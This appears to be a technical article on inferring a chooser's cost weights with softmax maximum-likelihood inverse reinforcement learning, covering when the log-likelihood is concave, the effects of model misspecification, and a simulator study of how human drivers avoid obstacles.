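The last sum measures how much better the states that followed were than the driver could expect. It averages zero under the true transition probabilities, but it is usually nonzero in a finite record and need not be convex or concave in the weights.

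*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a two-step example in which this term makes the log-likelihood non-concave. The chooser starts in state x. Action a leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. The first step has no reward. At the second step, action a gives a reward of θₓ in state x or θᵧ in state y, and action b gives no reward. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the chooser took b, landed in y and took a.

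The table compares the log-likelihood at two pairs of weights and at their midpoint. The third column leaves out the luck term.

| (θₓ, θᵧ) | Log-likelihood | Without the luck term | Luck term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | −1.29 | −0.35 | 0.95 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | −1.64 | −0.28 | 1.37 |
| (−4, 2) | −1.48 | −0.43 | 1.05 |

At the midpoint the log-likelihood is lower than at either end, so it isn't even quasiconcave. Without the luck term, the function lies above its chord, as concavity requires. If the record also contained an equal number of trajectories in which b led to x, the luck terms would cancel and the log-likelihood would be concave.

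### Which objective is concave

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, call maximum-likelihood estimation a concave problem when rewards are linear. This is consistent with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's non-convexity result, which concerns the log-likelihood of a finite record. Zeng and colleagues use the expected log-likelihood, averaged over all the trajectories that the observed person, the "expert", could produce. In that average the luck terms vanish and the values telescope even when transitions are random. (Their model has no last step, so they give later decisions geometrically smaller weights, which makes the values cancel in the same way.) Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who minimise the negative log-likelihood, agree that its expected value is convex.

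They also study a third objective, the min-max form. It looks for the reward function under which the observed behaviour falls least short of the best achievable behaviour, counting both reward and entropy. For linear rewards and trajectories that start in the same state, it maximises

average observed reward − V₁(s₁),

which is the log-likelihood without the luck term. This is concave because V₁ is convex. At an unconstrained maximum, the model's expected feature totals match the averages in the record, as they do for single choices.

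| Objective, with linear rewards | Deterministic transitions | Random transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log-likelihood | Concave | Concave |
| Log-likelihood of a finite record | Concave | Not concave in general |
| Min-max form on a finite record | Concave | Concave |

Each update in Zeng and colleagues' algorithm samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the current model, then moves the weights by the difference between their feature totals. Once the model's policy is optimal for the current weights, this update, averaged over the expert's possible trajectories, follows the gradient of the expected log-likelihood. But if the expert trajectories come from a fixed, finite record with random transitions, the update follows the gradient of the min-max form, which is concave but not exactly the record's log-likelihood, whose gradient has an extra part from the luck term.

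### What the min-max form gives up

As the number of trajectories grows, both the finite-record log-likelihood and the min-max form approach the expected objective. In a small record they can give different weights, and the min-max estimates may be less precise. The feature totals matched by the min-max form vary randomly with the transitions as well as the person's choices, so the inverse of the curvature no longer gives the covariance of the errors. The observer needs H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n instead, where H is the curvature for one trajectory, G is the covariance of its feature totals and n is the number of trajectories. With scale 1 and deterministic transitions, G equals H if the person follows the model, and the formula reduces to the usual H⁻¹/n.

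Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to use the data more efficiently when transitions are random and the model is correct. But its objective is not concave, so they leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to run.

Another way to keep concavity is to apply the softmax rule to whole paths even when transitions are random, multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its transitions. The log-likelihood is again a linear function minus a log-sum-exp. But this changes the value the chooser gives an uncertain action from the average E[V(s′)] to log E[exp V(s′)], which is at least as high. In the two-step example with weights (−4, 2), action b would be worth 1.55 instead of 1.07. Gleave and Toyer warn that this model implies risk-seeking behaviour. An observer who used it for a cautious driver would therefore misdescribe how the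 driver treats chance, even though the log-likelihood would be concave.

All the results in the table also require rewards that are linear in the weights. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, consider rewards computed by a neural network, to which the earlier optimality results do not apply. They prove that their algorithm comes close to a global optimum for certain very wide two-layer networks, which behave almost linearly near their random starting point. The number of steps needed for this guarantee grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the allowed error, so halving the error takes up to 256 times as many steps.

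## When the chooser does not follow the model

Because the log-likelihood is concave, a search finds the weights that fit best within the model. Even these weights may describe the driver badly if the driver doesn't choose by the softmax rule or cares about something the observer left out.

### What the estimate approaches

Suppose that in situation x the driver takes action u with a true probability P*(u | x), which need not follow the softmax rule for any weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's is

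Dₓ(θ) = Σᵤ P*(u | x) log( P*(u | x) / P(u | x) ),

where P(u | x) is the softmax probability with weights θ. The divergence is the average log-probability per choice that the model loses to a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

As the record grows, the average log-likelihood per choice approaches

Σₓ h(x) Σᵤ P*(u | x) log P(u | x) = constant − Σₓ h(x) Dₓ(θ),

where h(x) is the share of situation x in the record. The constant doesn't depend on θ, so the estimate approaches the weights with the smallest average divergence. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) gives this argument for models in general. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) credits the result to Huber and White and calls the limit the pseudo-true parameter.

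Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, prefers the name "least false" and proves the result for choices between two options. The proof uses concavity in the same way as the earlier argument for consistency. If the feature differences span the weight space, concavity ensures that the estimate has a single target even when the softmax model is wrong.

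This target depends on the shares h(x), and so on which situations the observer happened to sample. Suppose a driver chooses between a safe action and a risky one that take equal effort. The driver minds the square of the risk, so the log-odds of the safe action are 1 when the other action has a risk of 1, and 4 when it has a risk of 2. The observer's model makes the log-odds p times the risk. In a long record, the estimate approaches these values:

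| Encounters in the record | p | P(safe) at risk 1 | P(safe) at risk 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at risk 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 90 percent at risk 1 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Half at each | 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| All at risk 2 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| True probabilities | – | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Two observers who study the same driver at different obstacles would estimate different weights, and more data would only make each of them more certain. Hjort makes the same point about two laboratories that study one phenomenon with different sampling plans. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence of the fitted parameters on which cases are sampled.

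Comparing feature totals does not show that the driver departs from the model, because the model's expected total risk equals the driver's in every row of the table. An observer who cares mainly about dangerous encounters can give them more weight in the log-likelihood, as Hjort suggests. The function remains concave if the weights on the encounters are non-negative, and its maximum then gives the best fit for the situations that matter most. Adding a prior does not solve the problem, since Hjort shows that Bayesian estimates approach the same least false value as the record grows.

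The usual standard errors also rely on the model being right. If it is wrong, the covariance of the estimate from M choices is about J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/M, where J is the average curvature per choice and K is the average squared gradient per choice, both at the least false weights. This is called the sandwich formula, and it has the same form as for the min-max objective. In the half-and-half record with 1,000 encounters, the usual standard error of p is 0.074 and the sandwich formula gives 0.065. The usual error is too large in this record, but in other cases it is too small. The sandwich formula measures only the estimate's likely distance from the least false weights, so a small value is not evidence that those weights describe the driver.

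### Options that resemble each other

Under Luce's condition, other options don't change the odds between two actions. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that it fails when options are similar.

McFadden illustrates the failure with people who are equally likely to choose a bicycle or a pony. A second bicycle then becomes available, which differs from the first only in colour and trim. Those who want a pony still want one, so the pony keeps its probability of 1/2 and each bicycle has probability 1/4. The softmax rule keeps the odds between the pony and the first bicycle even, so it gives each of the three options probability 1/3.

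Replacing the exponential with another function doesn't help. Suppose each option has one value, and options with higher values are always more probable. When all three options are available, the pony is more probable than either bicycle, so it must have a higher value. It should then be chosen over a single bicycle more than half the time, but it isn't. McFadden concludes that a model has to account for similarity itself, as nested logit does by grouping similar options.

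In the obstacle example, suppose the observer keeps the fitted weights but lists the gentle swerve twice, perhaps as two nearly equal steering angles. The predicted share of gentle swerves rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and with ten copies it would be 0.94. Pitis gives a similar case for a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91 percent.

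A grid of steering angles always contains near-copies, and so does any sample of possible paths. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, therefore divide each option's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(u) ∝ exp(−cost(u)) / Σₖ s(u, uₖ).

The similarity s is largest for two options with the same features and falls towards zero as their features differ more. If the other actions are dissimilar to them, two identical gentle swerves each have a divisor of about 2, which brings their total share back to about 0.60. If the observer fixes the similarity measure before fitting, the divisor doesn't depend on the weights. Its logarithm is then a known amount added to each option's cost, so the log-likelihood of this model is also concave.

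Bobu and colleagues compared the softmax rule with LESS on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. In the control condition, participants chose between equally short paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5 percent went left. A separate group had two more paths on the right. The softmax rule predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. In fact, 41 percent did, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

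The second group had only 37 people, so the result is also compatible with a moderate effect of the extra paths. Participants favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicts. In simulations, inference worked better when it used the rule that had generated the choices, whichever rule that was. LESS therefore improves inference only to the extent that people group similar paths.

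Results with a robot arm were mixed as well. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, and Bobu and colleagues inferred their priorities using different random samples of alternative paths. When the mug had to stay clear of a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers for single demonstrations with up to 100 sampled paths, but showed no clear difference with 300 or more. When all twelve demonstrations were pooled, LESS was less consistent. The researchers had no independent record of what the participants wanted, so they could compare the methods' consistency but not their accuracy.

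### Actions the chooser never considered

The observer also has to guess which actions the driver considered. Suppose a driver goes straight twice and swerves gently six times, and never considers swerving hard. With the correct list of two actions, the data determine only p − q = ln 3. If the observer also lists the hard swerve, the record is separated, and both weights grow without bound while p − q approaches ln 3. The observer would conclude that the driver finds a hard swerve intolerable, although the record contains no information about the driver's view of it.

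Infinite weights are at least a sign that something is wrong, but the model can also fit perfectly with finite weights that are wrong. Suppose the driver has the original weights of 3.30 and 2.20 but notices the hard swerve in only half of the encounters. The long-run shares are then 0.225, 0.675 and 0.1. The softmax model with all three actions reproduces these shares exactly with p = 4.11 and q = 3.01, which lowers the ratio p/q from 1.5 to 1.37.

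*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

They measured the effect of such errors in four simulated grids containing patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set, and a robot used the softmax rule to infer the person's priorities, assuming the path came from a different set. The robot then acted on those priorities. Regret is how much less reward it earned than it would have if it had assumed the correct set, so a negative value means the error happened to help.

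| Where the best path was | Robot's set compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Smaller | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Larger | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Larger | 0.23 |
| Only in the robot's set | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the error often left the robot's chosen path unchanged. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In such cases, the person's path can be the worst one in the robot's set. For example, a person with only bad paths available picks the one with slightly less lava, while the robot assumes that shorter paths with less lava were also available. The robot then infers that the person wants long paths and lava, when the person wants to avoid both.

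The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret when the person would demonstrate the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under this condition, regret averages zero if each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's.

They suggest that designers should err towards a large set. This advice suits their simulation, in which the person always takes the best available path and so would have rejected any worse path that the robot adds. Real drivers sometimes take worse actions. The driver in our example would have swerved hard in a fifth of all encounters if that option had come to mind, so listing the swerve when the driver overlooked it distorts the inferred weights.

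### Choosers with systematic biases

Under the softmax rule, the chooser can make mistakes, but their probability depends only on cost and falls as cost rises. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points to well-documented departures from this pattern, including framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities. Such errors don't average out over a longer record of choices, because they are biased in a consistent direction.

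Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the resulting error in inferred rewards using simulated choosers whose true rewards they knew. They started from the standard recursive calculation of the best plan and altered one part at a time. Some choosers looked only a few steps ahead or discounted the future too heavily. Others overestimated their control over chance, were too optimistic or pessimistic, felt losses more than gains, or cared only about the best moment of an experience.

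In their main test, Chan and colleagues used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward settings. They computed the probability that an observer should assign to the true setting after watching the chooser. An observer who wrongly assumed softmax choice did far worse than one who knew the bias, and could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

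On a small grid, for example, a myopic chooser walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. An observer using the softmax model assumes that the chooser considered both, and so infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

When the observer knew the bias, most kinds of biased chooser could, with the right degree of bias, reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational chooser did. In a simulated motorway merge with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify the true reward.

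An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact degree often did better than one who assumed softmax choices, and even the wrong formula for myopia was better than none. This gives some support to models with a preview time, which include a simple form of myopia. But all the choosers were simulated, each with a single bias, and real drivers may have several at once.

The bias is hard to learn from the same choices. Tan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't distinguish a person who pursues a goal from one who pursues the opposite goal and reliably fails. In the softmax model, for example, reversing the signs of both the scale and the weights leaves every probability unchanged, so a driver who dislikes risk and usually avoids it looks the same as one who loves risk and usually picks the wrong action. Only the assumption that the scale is positive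 rules out the second driver.

### Varying the scale by observation

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in outside information about bias. They train a reward model, which scores the answers of a language model, on pairwise comparisons. The probability of preferring one answer is a softmax with scale β. Instead of using the same β throughout, they have another language model estimate the probability D that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

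β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))).

The constant t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With additive costs, each β would be a known number multiplying the features, so the log-likelihood would stay concave. (Their reward model is a neural network, for which there is no such guarantee.)

When the scale β varies between choices, the fitted reward can favour an answer that only a minority prefers. Suppose three people prefer a biased answer and one prefers the unbiased answer. Let r be the unbiased answer's reward minus the biased answer's. The log-likelihood is concave in r, and its slope at r = 0 is half of the unbiased choice's β minus three halves of the biased choices' β. The fitted reward therefore favours the unbiased answer only if the unbiased choice's β is more than three times the biased choices' β. If all four choices have the same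 β, the fitted reward favours the biased answer.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Language models trained with a fixed β answered correctly about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent for those trained with the varying β and 42.4 percent for a model without this training.

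The gain depended on how accurately the judge recognised each type of bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types it recognised with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55 percent. The preferences were artificial labels, so the experiment shows that the method can undo a known distortion when the judge can spot it. It is still unknown whether the method recovers what real people would prefer on reflection.

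### Omitted features

An observer who leaves out a feature can infer the wrong weights even if the driver follows the softmax rule exactly. Suppose the driver in the obstacle example also minds losing time. Going straight adds no delay, a gentle swerve adds one second and a hard swerve adds two. The delay is then always 2 minus the risk, so a weight r on delay has the same effect on the choices as subtracting r from the weight on risk. If r is 1, the driver's true weight on risk is 4.30, but the fitted p is 3.30. The observer would conclude that the driver accepts one and a half units of effort to avoid a unit of risk, when the driver would accept almost two.

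The fitted model still reproduces all three shares, so the error can't be detected from this record. To separate delay from risk, the observer needs to measure the delay and include some encounters in which the safer action isn't slower. A separate constant cost for each action can account for an omitted feature that is the same in every encounter, but these constants can be estimated alongside p and q only if the recorded features vary between encounters.

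An omitted feature that is unrelated to the recorded ones causes a different error, shrinking the fitted weights. Suppose the recorded features give log-odds of 2 in favour of swerving, and the omitted feature raises the log-odds by 2 in half of the encounters and lowers them by 2 in the other half. The driver swerves with probability 0.98 in one half and 0.50 in the other, or 0.74 overall, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. The driver therefore looks less consistent to the observer than they really are. The shrinkage affects all the weights, so their ratios are usually distorted less than their sizes.

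### Samples selected by the choice

Whether an encounter is recorded may depend on what the driver did. Suppose a recorder in the car saves every hard swerve, because sudden steering triggers it, but only a third of the other encounters. If the true shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, with hard swerves last, the recorded shares are 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43. The fitted weights are then p = 2.20 and q = 1.10, so their ratio is 2 instead of 1.5, and the driver seems more willing to make an effort to avoid risk than they are.

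If the observer knows the probability of saving each action, the remedy is the same as for sampled action sets. A saved choice has probability

P(u | saved) ∝ exp(−cost(u) + log(probability of saving u)).

With this correction, the estimates approach the true weights. An observer who doesn't know these probabilities can't distinguish the recorder's habits from the driver's priorities using only three shares from one obstacle.

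Selection by situation is less harmful. An observer who keeps only encounters on wet roads still gets the right weights if the softmax model is right for those encounters. If the model is wrong, the selection changes the shares h(x) and therefore the least false weights, as in the table at the start of this section.

### The case for the softmax model

Most of these problems, including a missing feature, a wrong action set and a selective recorder, would also mislead an observer who replaced softmax with any other rule for turning costs into probabilities. The weakness specific to softmax is independence of irrelevant alternatives, though Pitis argues that this property is reasonable when the actions are genuinely distinct.

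Pitis also extends the earlier derivation of the softmax rule to how an agent should value having a choice. The theorem adds the conditions that improving an action never makes the set of actions less valuable, and that an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Together with the conditions for softmax and standard assumptions about chance events, these conditions imply that the value of the set is the log-sum-exp of the values of its actions. In the obstacle example, losing the gentle swerve would lower this value by −ln(1 − 0.6) = 0.92, and losing either of the other actions would lower it by 0.22.

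These conditions are recommendations for designing an agent, so they support softmax more as a rule for artificial choosers than as a description of drivers, who may violate any of them.

The practical argument for the softmax model is that it is easy to fit. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, attribute the model's popularity to its simple formula, its globally concave log-likelihood and the supply of ready-made programs. Concavity also makes failures easier to interpret. If two softmax fits differ by more than chance would explain, the observer can rule out a false local maximum as the cause and look for a fault in the model or the data.

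### Refitting on fewer actions

Hausman and McFadden turn independence of irrelevant alternatives into a test. The observer fits the weights to all the choices, then discards one or more actions, along with the choices of those actions, and fits again. If the property holds, both fits estimate the same weights, and they should differ only by chance. With θ_C from the full set and θ_A from the smaller one, the test statistic is

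T = (θ_A − θ_C)ᵀ [Cov(θ_A) − Cov(θ_C)]⁻¹ (θ_A − θ_C),

which has approximately a chi-square distribution if the model is right. The comparison uses only those weights that the smaller set can determine.

Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1975 data on 1,408 American households, each with an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. Dropping the households without a dryer barely changed the weight on purchase price but nearly tripled the weight on running costs. The implied rate at which households discounted future savings fell from about 120 percent a year to about 40 percent. The test statistic was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, which rejects the model at the 99 percent level. A likely reason is that the two types of dryer are closer substitutes for each other than either is for having no dryer. But Hausman and McFadden stress that badly chosen features could also have caused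 the rejection.

The obstacle example can't fail this test. Dropping the hard swerve leaves two straight choices and six gentle ones, which give p − q = ln 3, as before. The test needs encounters with varied features. Pitis recommends a more direct check, in which an experimenter adds or removes an action and sees whether the odds between two others change. At the obstacle, the experimenter could block the hard swerve with a wall.

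### Predicting held-out choices

The observer can also check the model by predicting held-out choices, as in cross-validation, but how the observer splits the record matters. In the example of the driver who notices the hard swerve only half the time, the wrong weights reproduce the long-run shares exactly. They would therefore predict new choices at the same obstacle as well as any fixed probabilities could, so holding out choices at random would not reveal the error.

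Holding out a whole kind of situation is a more demanding test. In the example with squared risk, an observer who fits p = 1 to encounters at risk 1 predicts the choices there well. At risk 2, the same weight gives the safe action a probability of 0.88, but the true value is 0.98. The average log-probability per choice is −0.163, while the true probabilities would give −0.090. The difference, 0.073, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The observer doesn't know the true probabilities, but can estimate this difference by fitting a separate weight to some of the risk-2 encounters and comparing the two weights' predictions on the rest.

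## Fitted weights of human drivers

Jensen and colleagues fitted the model to six people steering around obstacles in a driving simulator, then tested the weights on stretches of road left out of the fit. Their study gives additive cost weights for real drivers and shows how much the meaning of those weights depends on the features and the grid of actions.

### The task and the features

The drivers were engineering students with an average of about four years' driving experience. Each drove a simulated 4.8-kilometre road at night three times, except for one who drove it four times, for a total of 19 trials. Tyres lay in the lane at four places, each hidden until the driver had rounded a bend. The drivers were told to stay in the lane, avoid the tyres and keep to 45 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second. There was no other traffic, but they had to steer with their non-dominant hand.

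The cost of an action is

A × (distance from the centre line)² + B × exp(−(distance to obstacle)²/0.3²) + C × (speed − 20)² + D × (acceleration)² + E × (turning rate)².

The first three features describe the future state and the last two describe the action. Each action combines an acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s², in steps of 0.1, with a turning rate between −0.5 and 0.5 radians per second, in steps of 0.05. The paper reports 400 actions, but these grids give 21 × 21 = 441.

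Jensen and colleagues fitted non-negative weights to each pass of each obstacle separately, which gave 76 fits for each of four preview times. The table shows how the weights varied across the 76 passes, using the best preview time for each.

| Weight on | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: distance from centre line | 0.248 | 0.544 | 0.939 |
| B: obstacle | 0.000 | 16.349 | 110.864 |
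| C: speed error | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| D: acceleration | 0.000 | 1.416 | 11.827 |
| E: turning rate | 14.233 | 40.782 | 99.543 |

The weights have different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. At the median weights, ending up one metre off the centre line adds 0.54 to the cost, accelerating at 1 m/s² adds 1.4 and turning at 0.1 radians per second adds 0.41. The overall scale of the weights may also differ from pass to pass. Taking ratios of weights within each fit would cancel that scale, but the paper reports only the distribution of each weight separately.

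The weights on lane position and turning are hard to estimate separately. Suppose the car is centred and pointing straight ahead on a straight road at 20 metres per second. With a preview time of 1.2 seconds, a turning rate u moves the previewed position sideways by 14.4u metres. The lane feature is then 207u² and the turning feature is u², so data from such moments determine only the sum 207A + E. Separating the two weights requires data from moments when the car is off centre, at an angle or in a bend.

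### The weight of zero on speed

At least half the fits gave speed a weight of zero to three decimal places. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the drivers did not prioritise the instruction to hold 20 metres per second. The drivers may still have cared about their speed. A driver who carefully held 23 metres per second would also get a weight of zero, because any positive weight would predict that the driver slows down.

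The model could estimate the preferred speed instead of assuming it. If the preferred speed is t, the cost C(v − t)² equals Cv² − 2Ctv plus a constant, which cancels out of the choice probabilities. Entering v² and v as two features, and allowing the weight on v to be negative, keeps the cost linear in the weights and the log-likelihood concave. The preferred speed is then minus the weight on v divided by twice the weight on v².

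### The range of the obstacle weight

The weight on the obstacle runs from 0 to 111, which suggests enormous differences in caution. But the obstacle feature is so narrow that large changes in its weight have little effect on how far away the model prefers to pass. If the tyre lies on the centre line and we ignore steering effort, the lowest-cost distance r satisfies

r² = 0.09 ln(B / 0.09A).

With the other weights at their medians, increasing B nearly sevenfold, from its median to its 95th percentile, raises r from 0.72 to 0.83 metres.

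Both distances are too short for a real car. The model treats the car as a point. If that point is the centre of a car 1.8 metres wide, it has to stay at least 1.05 metres from the centre of an obstacle 0.3 metres wide to avoid hitting it. At that distance, even a weight of 111 adds a cost of only 0.0005, so the fitted cost is almost the same for a scrape as for a comfortable miss.

Few samples carry information about B. At 20 metres per second, the previewed position moves 0.33 metres from one sample to the next, and accelerating or braking shifts it by at most 0.72 metres. An action can bring it within 0.6 metres of the tyre in only about eight samples per pass, and then only with one or two of the 21 turning rates. The weight therefore depends largely on a few nearly identical samples, which helps explain why it varies so much.

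The weight on the obstacle may be zero because the driver hit the tyre, as happened in two trials, or noticed it too late. The driver may also have moved aside so early that the few informative samples show nothing unusual.

Jensen and colleagues also simulated driving with one weight at a time set to its 5th or 95th percentile and the others at their medians. A high A kept the car closer to the centre line, a high B left more room around the tyre and a high D made acceleration steadier. Within the model, then, each weight had the effect its name suggests. However, the low setting for B, the obstacle weight, is zero, so those simulations compare a driver who avoids the tyre with one who ignores it.

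### A preview time at the edge of the grid

Jensen and colleagues tried preview times of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 seconds. The longest fitted best in 72 of 76 cases (94.7 percent), so the best value may be longer than 1.2 seconds. The tyres came into view about two seconds before the car would reach them, so times up to two seconds were worth trying.

Longer preview times would need a finer steering grid. At 1.2 seconds, neighbouring turning rates lead to positions 0.72 metres apart, but at two seconds the gap is 2 metres, so the tyre could lie between two options without affecting either. Since few samples involve the tyre, the preference for 1.2 seconds probably reflects ordinary lane keeping more than obstacle avoidance.

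### Predicting the second half of the course

For the prediction test, Jensen and colleagues left out the two trials with collisions. In each of the other 17, they fitted the weights to the first two obstacles and simulated 100 drives past the last two. They took the median position of the simulated cars at each moment and measured its distance from the driver's actual path.

| Seconds ahead | Median distance from path (m) | Largest distance (m) | Mean speed error (m/s) |
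|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.94 | – |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.66 | – |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.37 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 2.5 |

The distances, which look small for a 20-second forecast, measure only how far the simulated car is to the side of the driver's path. A car that follows the right path too slowly has no error by this measure. If the speed errors in the table always had the same sign, the simulated car would be about 25 metres ahead of or behind the driver's car after 20 seconds.

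The paper gives no baseline for the sideways errors, so they are also hard to judge. The lane was 3 metres wide and the drivers had been told to stay in it, so a program that followed the centre line might do nearly as well away from the tyres. Taking the median of 100 simulated drives also averages out their randomness, so the test does not show whether individual simulated drives vary as much as real ones.

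The model's speed was off by as much as 4 m/s, especially when the driver accelerated quickly. This may be partly because the grid has no acceleration above 1 m/s². The model also tended to underestimate speed in sharp turns. Jensen and colleagues suggest that drivers let the car drift towards the edge of the lane there, which reduces steering and lets them go faster.

The paper proposes using such models to warn of impending collisions, but the test is less relevant to safety because it excludes every trial in which the driver hit a tyre.

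### Differences between passes and between drivers

The table of weights pools all six drivers. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the weights characterise individuals. To show this, they would have to find that the weights differ more between drivers than between passes by the same driver, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

There is reason to expect large differences within individual drivers. In *Characterizing Within-Driver Variability in Driving Dynamics During Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers*, Ortiz, Thorpe and colleagues (2022) analysed what appears to be the same experiment, since the task, ethics approval and ages match. They compared each driver's first eight passes with the last four. Three drivers' early passes gradually became more like their last four, which Ortiz and colleagues interpreted as learning. Two drivers showed no trend. The sixth used both hands for the first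 four passes, against instructions, and later seemed to lose attention. A single set of weights fitted to such a driver would average over different ways of driving.

Ortiz and colleagues also report that the drivers had been told to avoid a tyre by moving into the opposite lane. In the fitted model, moving 3 metres sideways adds 4.9 to the cost at the median A, and moving beyond the first metre brings no further benefit. A driver who obeyed would therefore look either careless about lane position or inconsistent, and the fitted weights partly reflect the instructions.

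### Sixty samples a second

Ortiz and colleagues cut each pass into 1,100 samples, about 18 seconds of driving at 60 samples a second. With samples this close together, the usual standard errors would be much too small. Jensen and colleagues report no standard errors, so the spread across passes is the only guide to precision.

Car-following models predict a driver's acceleration from the speed and the gap to the car ahead, and studies of them show how long the dependence can last. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) found that drivers who accelerate more than expected are very likely to accelerate less than expected at some point in the next 5 to 10 seconds. Keeping one sample per second would therefore not make the samples independent. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) states that ignoring this correlation also biases the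 fitted parameters. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) includes a version in which the deviations are correlated over time.

One remedy for the softmax model is to fit several passes together and treat each pass as a single unit in the sandwich formula. The observer adds up the gradient within each pass before squaring it, which allows for any dependence within the pass. This changes only the standard errors, which would still be rough with a dozen passes per driver.

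### Has the driver seen the obstacle?

In a follow-up from the same group, *Using Artificial Potential Fields to Model Driver Situational Awareness*, Jensen, Luster and colleagues use the weights to estimate the probability that a driver is unaware of the tyre. They compare two hypotheses at every sample. Either the driver has noticed the tyre and the obstacle weight has its average value of about 30, or the driver has not and the weight is zero. The probability starts at one half, and Bayes' rule updates it at each sample. After each update, the method moves the result 5 percent of the way back towards one half so that later samples can still change it.

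One of the four selected passes ended in a collision, and the probability that the driver was unaware rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 about a second before impact. In a successful avoidance, the probability fell below 0.1 about a second before the car passed the tyre. It fell and then rose again when a driver swerved late, and it rose quickly when a driver passed very close without a collision.

The timing depends largely on the preview time. The predictions of the two hypotheses differ only once the previewed position reaches the tyre, so with a preview time of 1.2 seconds the method can't give a warning much more than 1.2 seconds before the driver reaches the tyre. The researchers acknowledge that it also can't distinguish a driver who hasn't seen the tyre from one who has seen it and is waiting to react. They had no independent record of what the drivers had noticed, so the four passes illustrate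 the method but don't measure its accuracy. They planned to add gaze tracking and more drivers.

### Other drivers, fitted the same way

An earlier study, *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020), applied the same likelihood to 100 vehicles recorded on a Californian highway. Each action in the model is a whole five-second trajectory, with about 30 per scene. The features include speed, comfort, closeness to other cars and how much the driver makes others brake.

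The average error in the final position in test scenes was 2.07 metres with separate weights for each driver, 2.68 metres with one set of weights for everyone, and 4.50 metres with standard traffic formulas. The difference between personal and shared weights is the kind of evidence that the simulator study lacks, but the test is biased towards personal weights. Huang and colleagues cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of driving into 50 five-second scenes, which must overlap, and chose the test scenes at random. Most test scenes therefore share some driving with the scenes used to fit that driver's weights. The comparison with the traffic formulas also favours the softmax model, because the error counts the best of its three most probable trajectories but only one trajectory from the formulas.

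The later self-driving planner in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps the linear cost and the likelihood but adds a separate module to predict how other road users will react to each candidate trajectory.

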